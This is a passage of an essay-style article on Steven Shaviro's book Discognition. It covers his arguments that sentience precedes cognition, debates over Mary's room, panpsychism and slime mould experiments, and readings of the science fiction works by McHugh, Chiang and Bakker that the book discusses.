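# Steven Shaviro's Discognition (2016): sentience, cognition and nonhuman minds

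## The book's thesis and how it was written, 2012 to 2016

*Discognition* is a 2016 book by the American cultural theorist Steven Shaviro about what it means to feel and to think. Shaviro reads science fiction alongside the philosophy of mind and neuroscience, and argues that sentience, the capacity to feel, is broader than cognition and comes before it. He asks what it is like to feel pain or see red, whether computers really think, whether plants and amoebas do, and whether people could understand intelligent aliens. The book's London publisher, Repeater Books, says in its description that philosophers and scientists still cannot answer these questions, and suggests that science fiction may help.

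Shaviro, born in 1954, taught English at the University of Washington from 1984 and at Wayne State University in Detroit from 2004, where he is now professor emeritus. The Center for Process Studies' profile *Steven Shaviro* credits him with thirteen books, on subjects from film theory to science fiction to Alfred North Whitehead, the English mathematician and philosopher who described the world as made of processes rather than lasting things. In 2023 he received the Science Fiction Research Association's award for lifetime contributions to scholarship, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Shaviro, Steven*. In *Diskognicija*, a 2023 review of the Croatian translation, Andrija Koštal describes *Discognition* as an attempt to join the two interests that run through all of Shaviro's work, popular culture and contemporary philosophy.

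### Feeling before knowing

Shaviro's argument depends on distinguishing sentience, affect, consciousness and cognition, which everyday speech often runs together. A woman absorbed in a novel may hunch her shoulders and draw in her feet as the room grows cold, without noticing the cold. It has still affected her, and Shaviro counts this capacity to be affected as sentience. She may also become irritable without any opinion about why. This is affect, or feeling considered apart from any judgement about it. Consciousness is awareness of one's own experience, as when she notices that she is cold. Cognition is the processing of information into concepts, judgements and knowledge, as when she works out that the boiler has gone off.

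Cognitivism is the view that mind is basically information processing or computation. A cognitivist would describe the whole evening in those terms, including her hunched shoulders. Nerves in the skin send temperature signals, and the brain compares them with a target and sends commands to the muscles. On this view, her irritability is useful because it prompts her to look for a cause. Affect therefore serves cognition, and Shaviro wants to reverse that ranking.

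The thermostat on the wall responds to the same cold. Marie-Luise Angerer (2019), in *Synaptic Chips, Non-Cognizers, and Wild Minds*, summarises Shaviro as holding that a thermostat and a plant can both sense, though neither is conscious. Shaviro accepts this even of the thermostat because he holds a form of panpsychism, in which some kind of feeling is present throughout nature. Many readers will resist the idea that thermostats feel, but they can still grant that the woman's body registered the cold before she was aware of it.

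Shaviro takes the separation of feeling from awareness from Whitehead. For both, consciousness is rarer than feeling, and most feelings are unconscious. An unconscious feeling is close to a contradiction in ordinary English, but Whitehead used "feeling" for something more basic than an emotion that a person could name. He meant a "valuation up" or a "valuation down", a leaning towards a thing or away from it before anyone forms a concept of it. The hunched shoulders would be a valuation down of the cold. In *Pulses of Emotion*, an essay on what Whitehead called his "critique of pure feeling", Shaviro quotes the claim that "the basis of experience is emotional" and concludes that questions about how and what we feel are more fundamental than questions about how we know.

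Shaviro then extends the point from feeling to thinking. As Koštal reports the position, thinking is much more than consciousness or the unconscious computations that cognitive scientists study, and it begins as something affective and aesthetic. Philosophers usually take a thought to be about something, which they call intentionality. The thought that the boiler has gone off, for example, is about the boiler. Shaviro holds that a process without any object comes before every such thought, and that thinking and feeling are the same at that stage. The woman's unease before she knows that the cold is bothering her is a fair model of this process.

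Shaviro argues for this order most compactly in a lecture abstract, which a philosophy blog posted as *Steven Shaviro on Discognition* (2013). He says that theorists who describe the mind as processing information or making representations keep finding elements that they can neither fit into their accounts nor leave out, so they treat them as extras. He proposes that these elements are the earliest forms of sentience and that all cognition depends on them. His reason is partly biological. Organisms accumulate and dissipate energy before they process information, so they are "affective before they are cognitive", and cognition is a late and only occasional result.

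The theorists' trouble alone does not establish the reversal. A theory that leaves something unexplained is incomplete, but what it leaves out need not have come first. The reversal therefore depends on the point about energy, and a cognitivist can reply that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is already using information about where the sugar is, and that one unable to do so would soon run out of energy. The biology better supports the more modest claim that organisms process information because things such as food or safety matter to them.

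Shaviro also appeals to earlier philosophers. Immanuel Kant held that a judgement of beauty starts from a single intuition for which no concept is adequate, so a person can find a particular rose beautiful without being able to state a rule that makes it so. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that an inner sensation is not a something, but not a nothing either. Shaviro uses these ideas, along with Whitehead's valuations, to describe real experience that is not knowledge of anything. These precedents lend the idea credibility but do not settle whether such experience comes before cognition or merely alongside it. Kant, for one, was describing creatures who already had concepts.

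Shaviro coined the word "discognition" for whatever disrupts cognition, exceeds its limits and also underlies it. A toothache comes close to fitting all three parts of this definition. The pain interrupts someone trying to follow an argument, and no description fully conveys it. A creature that nothing could hurt or please would also have little reason to work anything out. In a passage of the book reproduced in the blog post *Steven Shaviro: Discognition* (2017), Shaviro places the crucial distinction "between what can be cognized, and what cannot". He considers the difference between introspection and experiment less important, because both bring experience under concepts.

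### From blog and lecture to book

The fifth chapter has the earliest origins of any in the book. In January 2009 the science fiction writer Michael Swanwick wrote in *Back When All Our Minds Were Wild* that Shaviro had discussed Swanwick's ten-year-old story "Wild Minds" at length on his blog, The Pinocchio Theory. According to Angerer, Shaviro wrote the book's essays between 2012 and 2015.

Shaviro was using the title by the spring of 2013. He gave a lecture called "Discognition" at University College Dublin on 24 May 2013, and the UCD Humanities Institute's *List of Podcasts* includes the recording under that year. He also published a sixteen-page essay called *Discognition* in *Timing of Affect*, edited by Angerer, Bernd Bösel and Michaela Ott. The essay opens with the thought experiment that became the subject of chapter 1, but the lecture abstract contains no story and presents the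 thesis purely as philosophy, with Kant, Whitehead and Wittgenstein in support.

By 2 June 2015 Shaviro had posted a draft of the introduction on his blog. Part of it survives in a repost, *From cultural biases and ideologies to metaphor and aesthetic practices* (2015). He described the work as "the book I am trying to write this summer" and gave it the subtitle *Fictions and Fabulations of Sentience*. Fabulation is the invention of a coherent story that makes no claim to be fact. The published book has no subtitle, but in the last chapter Shaviro still describes sentience as a matter of fictions and fabulations. According to Schweitzer Online's bookseller record, *Discognition*, Repeater published the 300-page paperback on 17 March 2016, some nine months after the draft. That is quick for a book of philosophy, perhaps because at least some of the chapters already existed, as Angerer's dates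 suggest.

All seven chapter titles have the form "Thinking like …". Five of the chapters discuss published fiction. Koštal points out that chapter 1 deals with a philosopher's thought experiment and the last chapter with an organism, so Angerer is not quite right that a science fiction story stands at the centre of every chapter.

| Chapter | Text or organism |
|---|---|
| 1. Thinking like a philosopher | Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colour (1986) |
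| 2. Thinking like a computer | Maureen F. McHugh, "The Kingdom of the Blind" (short story, 2011) |
| 3. Thinking like an avatar | Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (novella, 2010) |
| 4. Thinking like a human being | R. Scott Bakker, *Neuropath* (novel, 2008) |
| 5. Thinking like a killer | Michael Swanwick, "Wild Minds" (short story, 1998) |
| 6. Thinking like an alien | Peter Watts, *Blindsight* (novel, 2006) |
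| 7. Thinking like a slime mould | *Physarum polycephalum*, a brainless organism, through recent laboratory research |
| Afterword | Twenty-two theses on nature |

Shaviro concedes in the introduction that the afterword's theses do not follow directly from his readings of the stories. He offers them as a broad frame into which all the book's arguments could fit.

### Science fiction as a method

Shaviro's case for using fiction starts with how scientists work. In the 2015 draft he prefers the account of Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers, two theorists of science, who hold that scientists get results by negotiating and forming alliances with the things they study. He rejects the image of the experimenter who tortures nature until she gives up her secrets, a phrase often wrongly credited to Francis Bacon, and Isaac Newton's declaration that he feigned no hypotheses. He takes from Whitehead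 the point that strict induction would have left science where it began, and that researchers also need "the play of a free imagination", controlled by coherence and logic.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called a similar step abduction. The discovery of Neptune shows how it differs from deduction and induction. Astronomers could deduce from Newton's laws and the known planets where Uranus ought to be. By induction from many sightings, they could conclude that it regularly strayed from that path. Neither method explained why. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and supposing a possible cause for observed effects in this way is abduction. Following Peirce, Shaviro holds that deduction and induction cannot suggest anything new. He adds that the self-correction for which people praise science can begin only after somebody has made a guess.

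So far this is hard to dispute. Shaviro then claims that science is never purely human or purely rational, and is largely continuous with art, myth, religion and narrative, and even with how other organisms make inferences. He cites the neurobiologist Björn Brembs on a shift in neuroscience "from input/output to output/input", in which researchers have come to see an animal less as a device that waits for a stimulus and more as one that acts and then registers the result, somewhat as an experimenter does.

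The continuity is convincing as an account of how guesses are made, but much less so as an account of how they are checked. Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. He had made the same kind of leap to predict Neptune, and only observation showed which guess was right. A novelist has no comparable way to check a guess.

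The plot of *Neuropath* depends on the theory that the self is an illusion. In Koštal's paraphrase, Shaviro thinks the novel's purpose, like that of science fiction generally, is to examine what would happen if a theory proved true, and people came to know this and began to live accordingly. He does not treat the novel as an illustration of the theory or think that it should argue for one. How people would live with the theory is a separate question from whether it is true, and laboratory results do not answer it, so someone has to imagine the effects on marriages, police work and private distress.

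Shaviro (2021) set out the method more fully in *Extreme Fabulations*. Mattia Petricola (2023), in *Review of Extreme Fabulations*, places the book in the line of inquiry that *Discognition* began. Shaviro distinguishes three things that science fiction writers do. They extrapolate, imagining what would follow if present trends continued. They speculate about the outcomes of processes that nobody controls or fully knows. They also fabulate, turning the vagueness of the future into an openly fictional story with characters who have to live through the change. He reserves the method for questions that neither argument nor evidence can settle, and he asks readers to take a story's premises literally, as facts within the story, before they look for a metaphor. He also quotes Whitehead's maxim that "it is more important that a proposition be interesting than that it be true".

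The obvious objection is that an author decides how a story ends. If the machine in a story has feelings, the writer gave it those feelings, so we can't conclude anything about real machines. Philosophers invent their thought experiments too, and Jackson already had an answer to his, which was that Mary does learn something when she leaves her black-and-white room. But he presented that answer as a claim, and other philosophers could accept the same set-up and dispute it. A novelist usually builds the answer into the events of the story, and makes it persuasive through means such as suspense and sympathy, which have nothing to do with whether it is correct.

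The book's premise is that science fiction stories can help readers step outside the cognitivist assumptions that Shaviro thinks restrict recent philosophy of mind and neurobiology too tightly. He calls this premise a hypothesis or a speculative wager, which answers the charge that he mistakes stories for evidence. This framing also limits what the stories can achieve, since a reader who steps outside an assumption may still decide that it was right.

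The wager could also fail if Shaviro found in the stories only what he already believed. There is some reason to suspect this. The 2013 abstract already contains the central thesis without drawing on fiction, and Koštal finds that Shaviro's own philosophical position is largely concealed in the readings and clearest in the afterword. But Shaviro also chose a book sharply at odds with his defense of sentience. Bakker built *Neuropath* around a theory that nobody's first-person reports of feelings deserve any credence.

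## Experience without concepts: Mary, the slime mould and the theses on nature

Shaviro opens his defence of felt experience with a thought experiment that philosophers of mind have argued over for forty years. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and screens she has learned everything that science can teach about colour. Then she walks out and sees a ripe tomato. Frank Jackson used her story against physicalism, the view that every fact is a physical fact:

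1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a fact she did not know, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So at least one fact is not physical, and physicalism is false.

The fact she learns concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. In his version, her captors try to fool her with a bright blue banana. She spots the trick at once, because she knows exactly how a yellow banana would affect her nervous system, and this one has a different effect. Dennett thinks people find Jackson's story convincing because they imagine someone who knows a great deal about colour, when they should imagine someone who knows everything about it.

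David Lewis agrees that seeing the tomato changes Mary but denies that it gives her information. He thinks she gains the ability to recognise red on sight, remember it and imagine it, much as a person who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill. Michael Tye and Brian Loar reply that Mary gains new knowledge but learns no new fact. On their view, she acquires a concept of red experience that people normally get only by having one, and she applies it to a brain state she already knew under its scientific name. Similarly, an astronomer who knows all about Venus may still be surprised to learn that the light over the barn is Venus.

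Jackson himself became a physicalist in the late 1990s. He had held that qualia have no physical effects. If so, the felt redness cannot be what makes Mary gasp at the tomato or makes philosophers believe in qualia, and Jackson could no longer believe this. He now thinks that seeing red is a physical way of representing the world, and that the impression of an extra property is an illusion.

Koštal reports that Shaviro finds the philosophers' answers well argued but complains that Jackson, Dennett, Lewis and Tye all avoid the most interesting question, which is how to account for felt experience at all. The story fascinates Shaviro because it makes an ordinary sight strange. Nobody doubts that red looks some way to them, but hardly anybody can say anything useful about how it looks.

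This criticism is unfair to Dennett, who answers the question by saying that nothing fits the philosophers' description of qualia. It is fairer to Lewis, because while Mary stares at the tomato, its look does not seem to be an ability to do something later.

Shaviro argues that philosophers avoid qualia because some part of every experience escapes concepts. Kant held in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that intuitions without concepts are blind, so sensing alone gives no knowledge. Shaviro counters this with Kant's later account of beauty, and treats the look of red as Kant treated the beauty of a rose.

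None of this supports Jackson's conclusion that physicalism is false. If concepts cannot fully capture experience, that may show only a limit of concepts. Reading a complete description of a marathon does not tire the reader's legs, but nobody infers from this that running is not physical.

### Two shades of red

Shaviro finds more specific support in the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the British philosopher David Roden. Suppose someone looks at two paint cards in neighbouring shades, Red-31 and Red-32. She can see that they differ when they are side by side. An hour later she looks at one card alone and cannot say which it is. She knows only that it is red, perhaps a warm red. Roden (2013), in *Nature's Dark Domain*, cites an estimate that people can discriminate around ten million colour differences but have only about thirty words for colours. A larger vocabulary would not help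 her, because she could not reliably match a private name such as "Red-31" to the card.

Roden calls a feature of experience "dark" if having it gives a person no understanding, explicit or implicit, of its nature. In another of his examples, he suspects that most listeners could tell an eight-second passage of Iannis Xenakis's *Concret PH* from a loop that repeats its first second eight times. They would hear that the loop lacks something but couldn't recognise the missing structure elsewhere. Roden argues that the experience of time is dark too. The philosopher Edmund Husserl described each moment of hearing a melody as holding on to the note just past and anticipating the next. On his account, this structure recurs at every scale, however small, so no finite mind could inspect all of it.

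The American philosopher Diana Raffman had already used the paint cards to argue against Loar and Tye's reply to Jackson. Loar and Tye explain the special feel of an experience by the special concept under which a person recognises it. Raffman objects that people can see Red-31, but nobody has a concept that would let them recognise it again, because memory keeps only coarse categories.

Metzinger is an awkward ally for Shaviro because he used the finest shades of experience to argue against qualia in the traditional sense. Philosophers had taken a quale to be something simple and private that its owner can identify by introspection, but people cannot identify the finest shades this way.

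Roden therefore concludes that introspection cannot be the final authority on experience, and that cognitive scientists and neuroscientists must study the dark parts from outside. The philosopher Evan Thompson objected that careful first-person description can also give science new concepts. In *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena*, Roden (2014) accepted this and said he denied only that reflection "alone and unaided" can settle what our experience is.

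Shaviro accepts that dark experience exists but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. In the passage reproduced in *Steven Shaviro: Discognition*, he argues that dark experience resists experiment as well as introspection.

The paint cards are a good test of this answer. An experimenter can show hundreds of pairs in random order and record how often the viewer tells them apart. She can also measure how the cells in the viewer's eye respond to each card and build a model to predict which new pairs the viewer will confuse. She then knows a good deal about the viewer's experience of Red-31 that the viewer did not learn from introspection, as Roden said would happen.

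Shaviro can reply that the experimenter still has not captured how Red-31 looks, but the same is true of plain red, which the viewer can recognise and name. Mary had not captured how red looks before she left her room either. Darkness therefore adds nothing to the reply. The viewer's lack of a concept for the shade does not show that nobody could form one, and unless Shaviro can show that, his answer rests on the older puzzle about qualia.

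His best defence is that concepts are general and each experience is singular, so no concept can fully capture this glimpse of red. But a particular pebble is singular too, and no description exhausts it, so if singularity is what resists concepts, the resistance is not unique to feeling. There is also some evidence that people overestimate how much concepts leave out. In George Sperling's experiments, subjects who saw twelve characters for a twentieth of a second said they had seen all or nearly all of them, but could identify only about four. Some philosophers infer that we experience more than we can report. Roden points out that experience may instead be vaguer than it seems, in which case a dark experience need not contain much hidden detail.

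### An organism without a brain

Mary has an experience that her science could not give her. In the last chapter, Shaviro turns to the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which solves problems without, as far as anyone can tell, knowing that it does. It has no neurons and spends much of its life as a yellow film of protoplasm with many nuclei and no internal cell walls, creeping about a centimetre an hour.

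Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth published the best-known experiment on the slime mould *Physarum* in *Nature* in 2000. They placed pieces of it throughout a small maze, where the pieces merged into one organism that filled every corridor. Then they put blocks of oat-flavoured agar at two points. Four hours later the organism was withdrawing from the dead ends, and after eight it had become a single thick tube joining the two blocks. It arrived at this route by withdrawing from the rest of the maze, rather than by exploring the maze and working out a path. At one fork, where the branches measured 33 and 41 millimetres, the tube always took the shorter. At another, where they measured 44 and 45, it took each about equally often.

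Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues reported a larger test in *Science* in 2010. They laid out 36 food sources in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo and put the slime mould where Tokyo would be. After 26 hours it had spread across the dish and thinned into a network. The slime mould's networks averaged about 1.75 times the length of the shortest network that could join the same points, compared with 1.8 for the real railway, and travel between points was about as direct. Rhizome's *Many Heads, No Brain* reports Nakagaki's suggestion that the slime mould may have improved on the railway's design. However, breaking a link at random would cut off part of the slime mould's networks in at least 14 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the railway.

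The book certainly discusses another finding, on memory. *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime as it crawls and tends to avoid ground that already has slime on it. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues put a U-shaped trap between the organism and some sugar. On clean agar, 96 per cent of the slime moulds reached the sugar within five days. When the researchers coated all the agar with slime beforehand, so that a fresh trail added no information, only 33 per cent did. Shaviro writes, in a passage that Rhizome quotes, that here "the map actually coincides with the territory". He had mentioned the maze result in a 2010 blog post, *Fruit Flies and Slime Molds*, and Koštal says that the chapter draws on several experiments about *Physarum*'s ability to compute.

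These results are strong evidence that an organism can solve spatial problems and keep a useful record of where it has been without a central organ for either. A simple rule explains much of the network-building: tubes thicken when they carry more fluid and wither when they carry less. Tero's team put that rule into a mathematical model and got comparable networks. Shaviro has good grounds for saying that thinking, if this counts as thinking, is one bodily process among others, like breathing and feeding, and that the whole organism in its surroundings does the work of a brain.

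Shaviro is less convincing when he argues that every computation carries the bias of its inputs, so that no computation is better than another, only different. Biased inputs do not prevent anyone from comparing the results. The Tokyo researchers, for example, ranked networks by total length, directness and resilience, and the railway ranked first on resilience.

Shaviro also sees in *Physarum* something like a zero degree of sentience and decision. The 2010 post shows how he reached this view. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman had offered slime moulds a choice between rich food under bright light, which harms them, and poorer food in the dark. The moulds' preference between two foods could change when the researchers added another, as human shoppers' preferences do. Individual moulds also chose differently, even though the researchers had controlled for weight, nutrition and genes. Latty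 and Beekman suspected that feedback had amplified small initial differences. Shaviro accepted that but also saw a margin of spontaneous decision in the variation. The variation cannot show this, since a fully determined system can also magnify tiny differences, as the weather does. Even if part of the choice were truly random, that would not show that the slime mould feels anything.

Stevan Harnad makes the general objection in *Learning and Feeling* that the capacity to learn is necessary for sentience but not sufficient, and that words like "intelligence" tempt people to see a feeling mind where there may be none. Evan Thompson, in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, is more sympathetic to Shaviro's side but argues that an organism can respond differently to what is good and bad for it without anything feeling good or bad. Thompson also finds the case for restricting sentience to animals inconclusive,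 so the question seems best left open for *Physarum*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Can Slime Molds Think?*, scientists still did not know in 2021 how it processes the signals from its own sensors.

Shaviro expects no experiment to reveal what *Physarum* undergoes. He argues that this is inaccessible even to *Physarum* itself, much as Red-31 is partly inaccessible to the person who sees it. This is why he ends the chapter by calling sentience a matter of fictions and fabulations. But the comparison assumes that *Physarum* experiences something, which is in dispute, whereas the person with the paint cards can at least say that she saw something.

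### From information to feeling

The argument that would license the comparison comes in the afterword. Shaviro had not always been a panpsychist. He rejected the view in his 2009 book on Whitehead, Kant and Gilles Deleuze, as Nocek (2015), in *On Aesthetics and Mentality in Speculative Philosophy Today*, points out, and adopted it over the next few years. The afterword's twenty-two theses describe a nature full of energy gradients and flows of information, in which human beings have no special place. *Nature in Man or Man in Nature*, a collection of student posts about the theses, mentions Shaviro's example of a virus. A sick person feels the symptoms and never perceives the virus, but her body is processing information about it. From Koštal's account one can reconstruct the main argument:

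1. Anything that processes information must have at least a minimal degree of sentience.
2. Every physical event processes information as well as transforming energy.
3. So everything in nature is sentient to some degree.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that processing information requires sentience. Many physicists would accept that information is everywhere, in the sense that the state of one thing depends on the state of another, as a tree's rings depend on past rainfall. Anyone who already thinks that processing requires feeling will conclude that trees and pocket calculators feel, but further examples of processing give no evidence of feeling to anyone who doesn't.

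Whether the claim is true depends on what Shaviro means by sentience. If he means only the capacity to be affected, the claim is close to a definition, since nothing can process information without being changed by it. Panpsychism then amounts to the view that everything can be changed by something, which Dennett could readily accept. If sentience means that there is something it feels like, as there is for Mary when she sees the tomato, the conclusion is startling, but the claim needs an argument. Shaviro needs this second sense in the chapter on Mary, but his premise is easy to accept only in the first.

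The theses are also hard to reconcile with Shaviro's biological point that organisms handle energy before they process information. If every physical event does both, no organism can do one before the other. He could say that he uses "information" differently in the two places, but then he would need to specify which kind requires feeling.

Shaviro had other arguments for panpsychism. At a 2012 conference, which Ivakhiv (2012), in *NT5*, live-blogged, he drew on the British philosopher Galen Strawson to argue that experience is the thing we can be surest of, that it belongs to the physical world, and that it could not have arisen from matter wholly without it. He concluded that matter must have had experience from the start, at least potentially. The word "potentially" weakens the conclusion considerably, because matter could have the potential for experience without having any, just as flour,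 eggs and sugar are potentially a cake before any cake exists. Strawson's own version requires actual experience in matter, and it rests on the conviction that no arrangement of unfeeling parts could ever feel. Many people share this conviction, but physicalists deny it, and Mary's story was supposed to help decide who is right.

Shaviro also borrowed from Sam Coleman the idea that physics describes how things act on one another but leaves out what they are in themselves. Experience could be what it leaves out. This is probably the most respectable argument for panpsychism, though the missing part could equally be something nobody has thought of. Shaviro's 2014 book *The Universe of Things*, reviewed in The New Inquiry's *Panpsychism's Labyrinth*, gives another argument. If all things exist in the same sense, then the categories we apply to ourselves must also apply to a hailstone, so the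 hailstone must have a point of view too. But things can exist in the same sense without sharing every property. Shaviro told the 2012 audience that nobody can prove the inner life of a neutrino, and asked instead for "an extension of sympathy".

Tye's later work gives reason to question the phrase "to some degree". In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, Tye (2023) describes his conversion to a form of panpsychism. He argues that people can be unsure whether they feel pain or only pressure at the dentist, but that there are no borderline cases of feeling something or other. Every plausible physical basis for consciousness does have borderline cases, so he concludes that consciousness must exist at the most fundamental level of nature. Yet he rejects the view that everything is conscious. He finds it very hard to believe that a thermometer is, and calling it slightly conscious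 does not help, he adds, because consciousness does not come in degrees. Shaviro separates sentience from consciousness, but Tye is talking about any felt experience at all, which is the rich sense of sentience Shaviro needs, so a thermostat that felt even a little would be conscious in Tye's sense.

Panpsychists then have to explain how small feelings could make up one mind, which philosophers call the combination problem. Tye uses the experience of red to show the difficulty. Suppose the particles in Mary's brain each have some tiny experience. None of these is an experience of red, and Mary doesn't notice any tiny experiences when she looks at the tomato, since red seems to have no parts. So why should the particles' experiences add up to her experience of red, or to anything? Similarly, gathering a crowd of people, each with a private feeling, does not create a further person who has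 all those feelings.

Whitehead offers the best reply open to Shaviro. *Physicalism and Its Discontents* (2019) argues that Whitehead's version of panpsychism avoids many of the difficulties facing versions built on lasting substances and their properties. For Whitehead the basic units are brief events. Each event takes up the feelings of earlier events and unifies them into a new feeling, which later events take up in turn. At each moment a new event in Mary's brain inherits feelings from a vast number of others and simplifies them, so that many faint feelings reach her as one patch of red. Feelings combine through inheritance over time, as when a listener hears each note of a tune in the light of the notes before it, so the account does not need to add Mary's particles together.

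This removes the idea that tiny minds combine into a big one, which was the worst part of the problem. It does not explain why a brain should produce these unifying events, or why the result should look red. It also raises a difficulty for Shaviro. Whitehead's followers usually distinguish a living animal, in which some events draw the rest together, from an aggregate such as a rock, whose smallest parts may feel though the rock does not. Sjöstedt-H (2018), in *Panpsychism*, similarly separates panpsychism from the animist belief that rivers and winds each have a spirit. A thermostat seems much more like a rock than an animal, in which case the metal in it may feel something, but the thermostat does not feel the cold.

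## Machines, altered humans and aliens in the book's five works of fiction

In Maureen McHugh's story "The Kingdom of the Blind" (2008, reprinted in her 2011 collection *After the Apocalypse*), software called DMS runs the thermostats, lights and much of the record-keeping for a chain of American hospitals. One afternoon the lights at one hospital go off and on again in a wave, and minutes later the same thing happens at a second and a third. Two technicians, Sydney and Damien, begin to wonder whether DMS is aware.

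The technicians have trouble getting DMS's attention, because it senses only data. It monitors security cameras, but only to check that they point the right way. The technicians send it a pattern of ones and zeros a thousand times, and DMS files every copy as junk. Later Damien cuts it off from the lights, so that any attempt to make the wave only sets off a printer. DMS tries anyway. Sydney sends her pattern again, and DMS immediately makes another attempt. This happens three times, but the fourth time DMS does nothing. Sydney takes this as proof that it is choosing, because ordinary software just runs.

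According to Koštal, Shaviro takes the story to suggest that an affective, even "autistic", model of consciousness may be more widespread and more basic than the currently favoured cognitive model. Shaviro seems to mean a mind that responds to its surroundings without reflecting on itself or noticing anyone else. "Autistic" is a poor label for this, since autistic people do reflect on themselves and notice others.

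McHugh's story supports Shaviro's point about reflection. Sydney pictures DMS as a small shark swimming through data, unaware that she exists. But Shaviro also needs DMS to feel something, and the story gives little sign that it does. Sydney thinks it has no survival instinct and doesn't care about anything outside itself. It does process a great deal of information, and has learned some epidemiology from corrections sent by federal health agencies. A cognitivist could call DMS a case of cognition without feeling.

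The fourth trial is the best evidence for Shaviro. Sydney supposes that DMS stopped because ones and zeros were not interesting enough, which would be a very simple case of what Whitehead called a valuation down. A program that stopped after three attempts would behave the same way, and Sydney never checks how often DMS would have tried again without her pattern. McHugh concedes in the story that a glitch could explain it all. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* she said she did not know how anyone could tell whether a system was self-aware.

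### Creatures that learn by playing

Ted Chiang's machines have much more obvious feelings. In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company sells "digients", playful software creatures with animal or robot bodies, as pets for a virtual world. They start out knowing "practically nothing", so the company hires Ana, who used to work with animals, to help raise them. Yaziji (2024), in *The Moth and the Bat*, describes how the market makes the digients obsolete, and Ana and her colleague Derek have to find a way to keep caring for theirs.

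Shaviro uses the novella against two well-known accounts of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker describes the mind as a set of computational modules that natural selection shaped for tasks such as seeing, speaking and understanding other people. Shaviro objects that this reduces the mind to its modules. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts machines far more intelligent than any human, and Shaviro objects that this superintelligence leaves out affect and the body. He argues that emotions matter more than cognitive skills in the digients, who can carry out cognitive tasks only because they are caught up in what he calls an adventure of affect.

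This is a believable account of how Ana's pupils learn. A digient that enjoys her company will practise a dull skill to please her, as a child might. But it is a weak argument against Pinker, who thinks that emotions set the brain's goals and that they do so by computation. The digients are programs, so any feelings they have run on code, as Pinker would expect.

Kurzweil's view is more vulnerable, because Chiang has Ana conclude that there is no shortcut to the common sense a person acquires in twenty years of living. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an essay in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, likewise traces the digients' intelligence to the slow build-up of everyday experience. But a slow education does not have to be emotional, and some cognitive work seems to require neither slow learning nor emotion. *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness*, a 2026 reply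 to Chiang's later views, points out that language models have produced new mathematical proofs. They did so without a childhood or a carer like Ana. Shaviro could describe the rewards used in their training as a kind of affect, but that would stretch the word well beyond anything in the novella.

Chiang himself denies that such models feel. In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, he imagines asking a language model for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. Nobody would think either man had become conscious, and Chiang argues that the "helpful AI chatbot" a user talks to is just as fictional. In a passage quoted in botwerks (2026), *bodies. they're gonna need bodies*, he adds that an emotion such as desperation is inseparable from stress hormones flooding a body.

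80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* objects that a mechanical description cannot rule out consciousness, since someone could describe a brain mechanically too. This is a good reply to the first argument, because the system writing Caesar's lines could feel something even though Caesar is fictional. It does not address the second argument, on which Chiang is close to Shaviro. Taken literally, though, a test based on hormones would also exclude the digients, whose bodies are virtual.

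### The Argument

R. Scott Bakker's *Neuropath* is set in a near future of climate damage and, as Strange Horizons notes, an endless War on Terror. Thomas Bible, a psychology professor and divorced father of two, has a theory that everyone calls the Argument. His old friend Neil Cassidy, a neurosurgeon, sets out to prove it by kidnapping people and altering their brains.

Angerer quotes Shaviro's one-line summary of the Argument, "We are not what we think we are." According to the Argument, people cannot observe the brain processes that produce their thoughts and choices. The reasons they give afterwards are rationalisations or outright inventions, so nobody's account of their own mind deserves belief. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" becomes "[I]t thinks, therefore I was".

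Real experiments give this idea some support. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected a snowy scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left, which controls speech. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so he gave a plausible reason without any sense that he was guessing. This shows that people can sincerely invent reasons, but not that they always do. The researchers could spot the invention only because they knew the true cause.

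Bakker later developed the Argument on his blog as Blind Brain Theory. Brains evolved to deal with food, predators and other people, and they have very little information about their own workings. They have no information about how much they are missing. Similarly, nobody sees a black border around their field of vision, because seeing one would require sight beyond the edge. Bakker thinks that people mistake the little information they have about themselves for the whole, and that this is why each person feels like a single self who decides freely.

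In Krašovec and Bauer's interview *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, Bakker says that while he speaks he is unaware of what his brain is doing, or even of his tongue brushing his teeth. People get along despite this blindness by responding to simple cues from one another. He thinks philosophers go wrong when they use these social shortcuts to work out what meaning or knowledge is.

He insists that the theory is empirical and expects neuroscience to settle it, though he does not look forward to being right: "The proof really is in the empirical pudding." He says teachers used to call some students lazy, but can no longer do so once they know the neurological cause of a student's behaviour. He expects such explanations, together with machines built to exploit people's social cues, to make moral judgement steadily less workable, and calls the outcome a "semantic apocalypse". In *From Scripture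 to Fantasy* (2017), he compares this to the way science made scriptural accounts of the universe look like fantasy, and predicts that the same will happen to traditional accounts of the soul.

Neuroscience can test how well people know their own minds, but it could not show by itself that the self is an illusion, because that also depends on what counts as a self. If people turned out to be very bad at introspection, one could conclude either that they have no selves or that they have selves they know poorly.

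### Brassier's defence of reason

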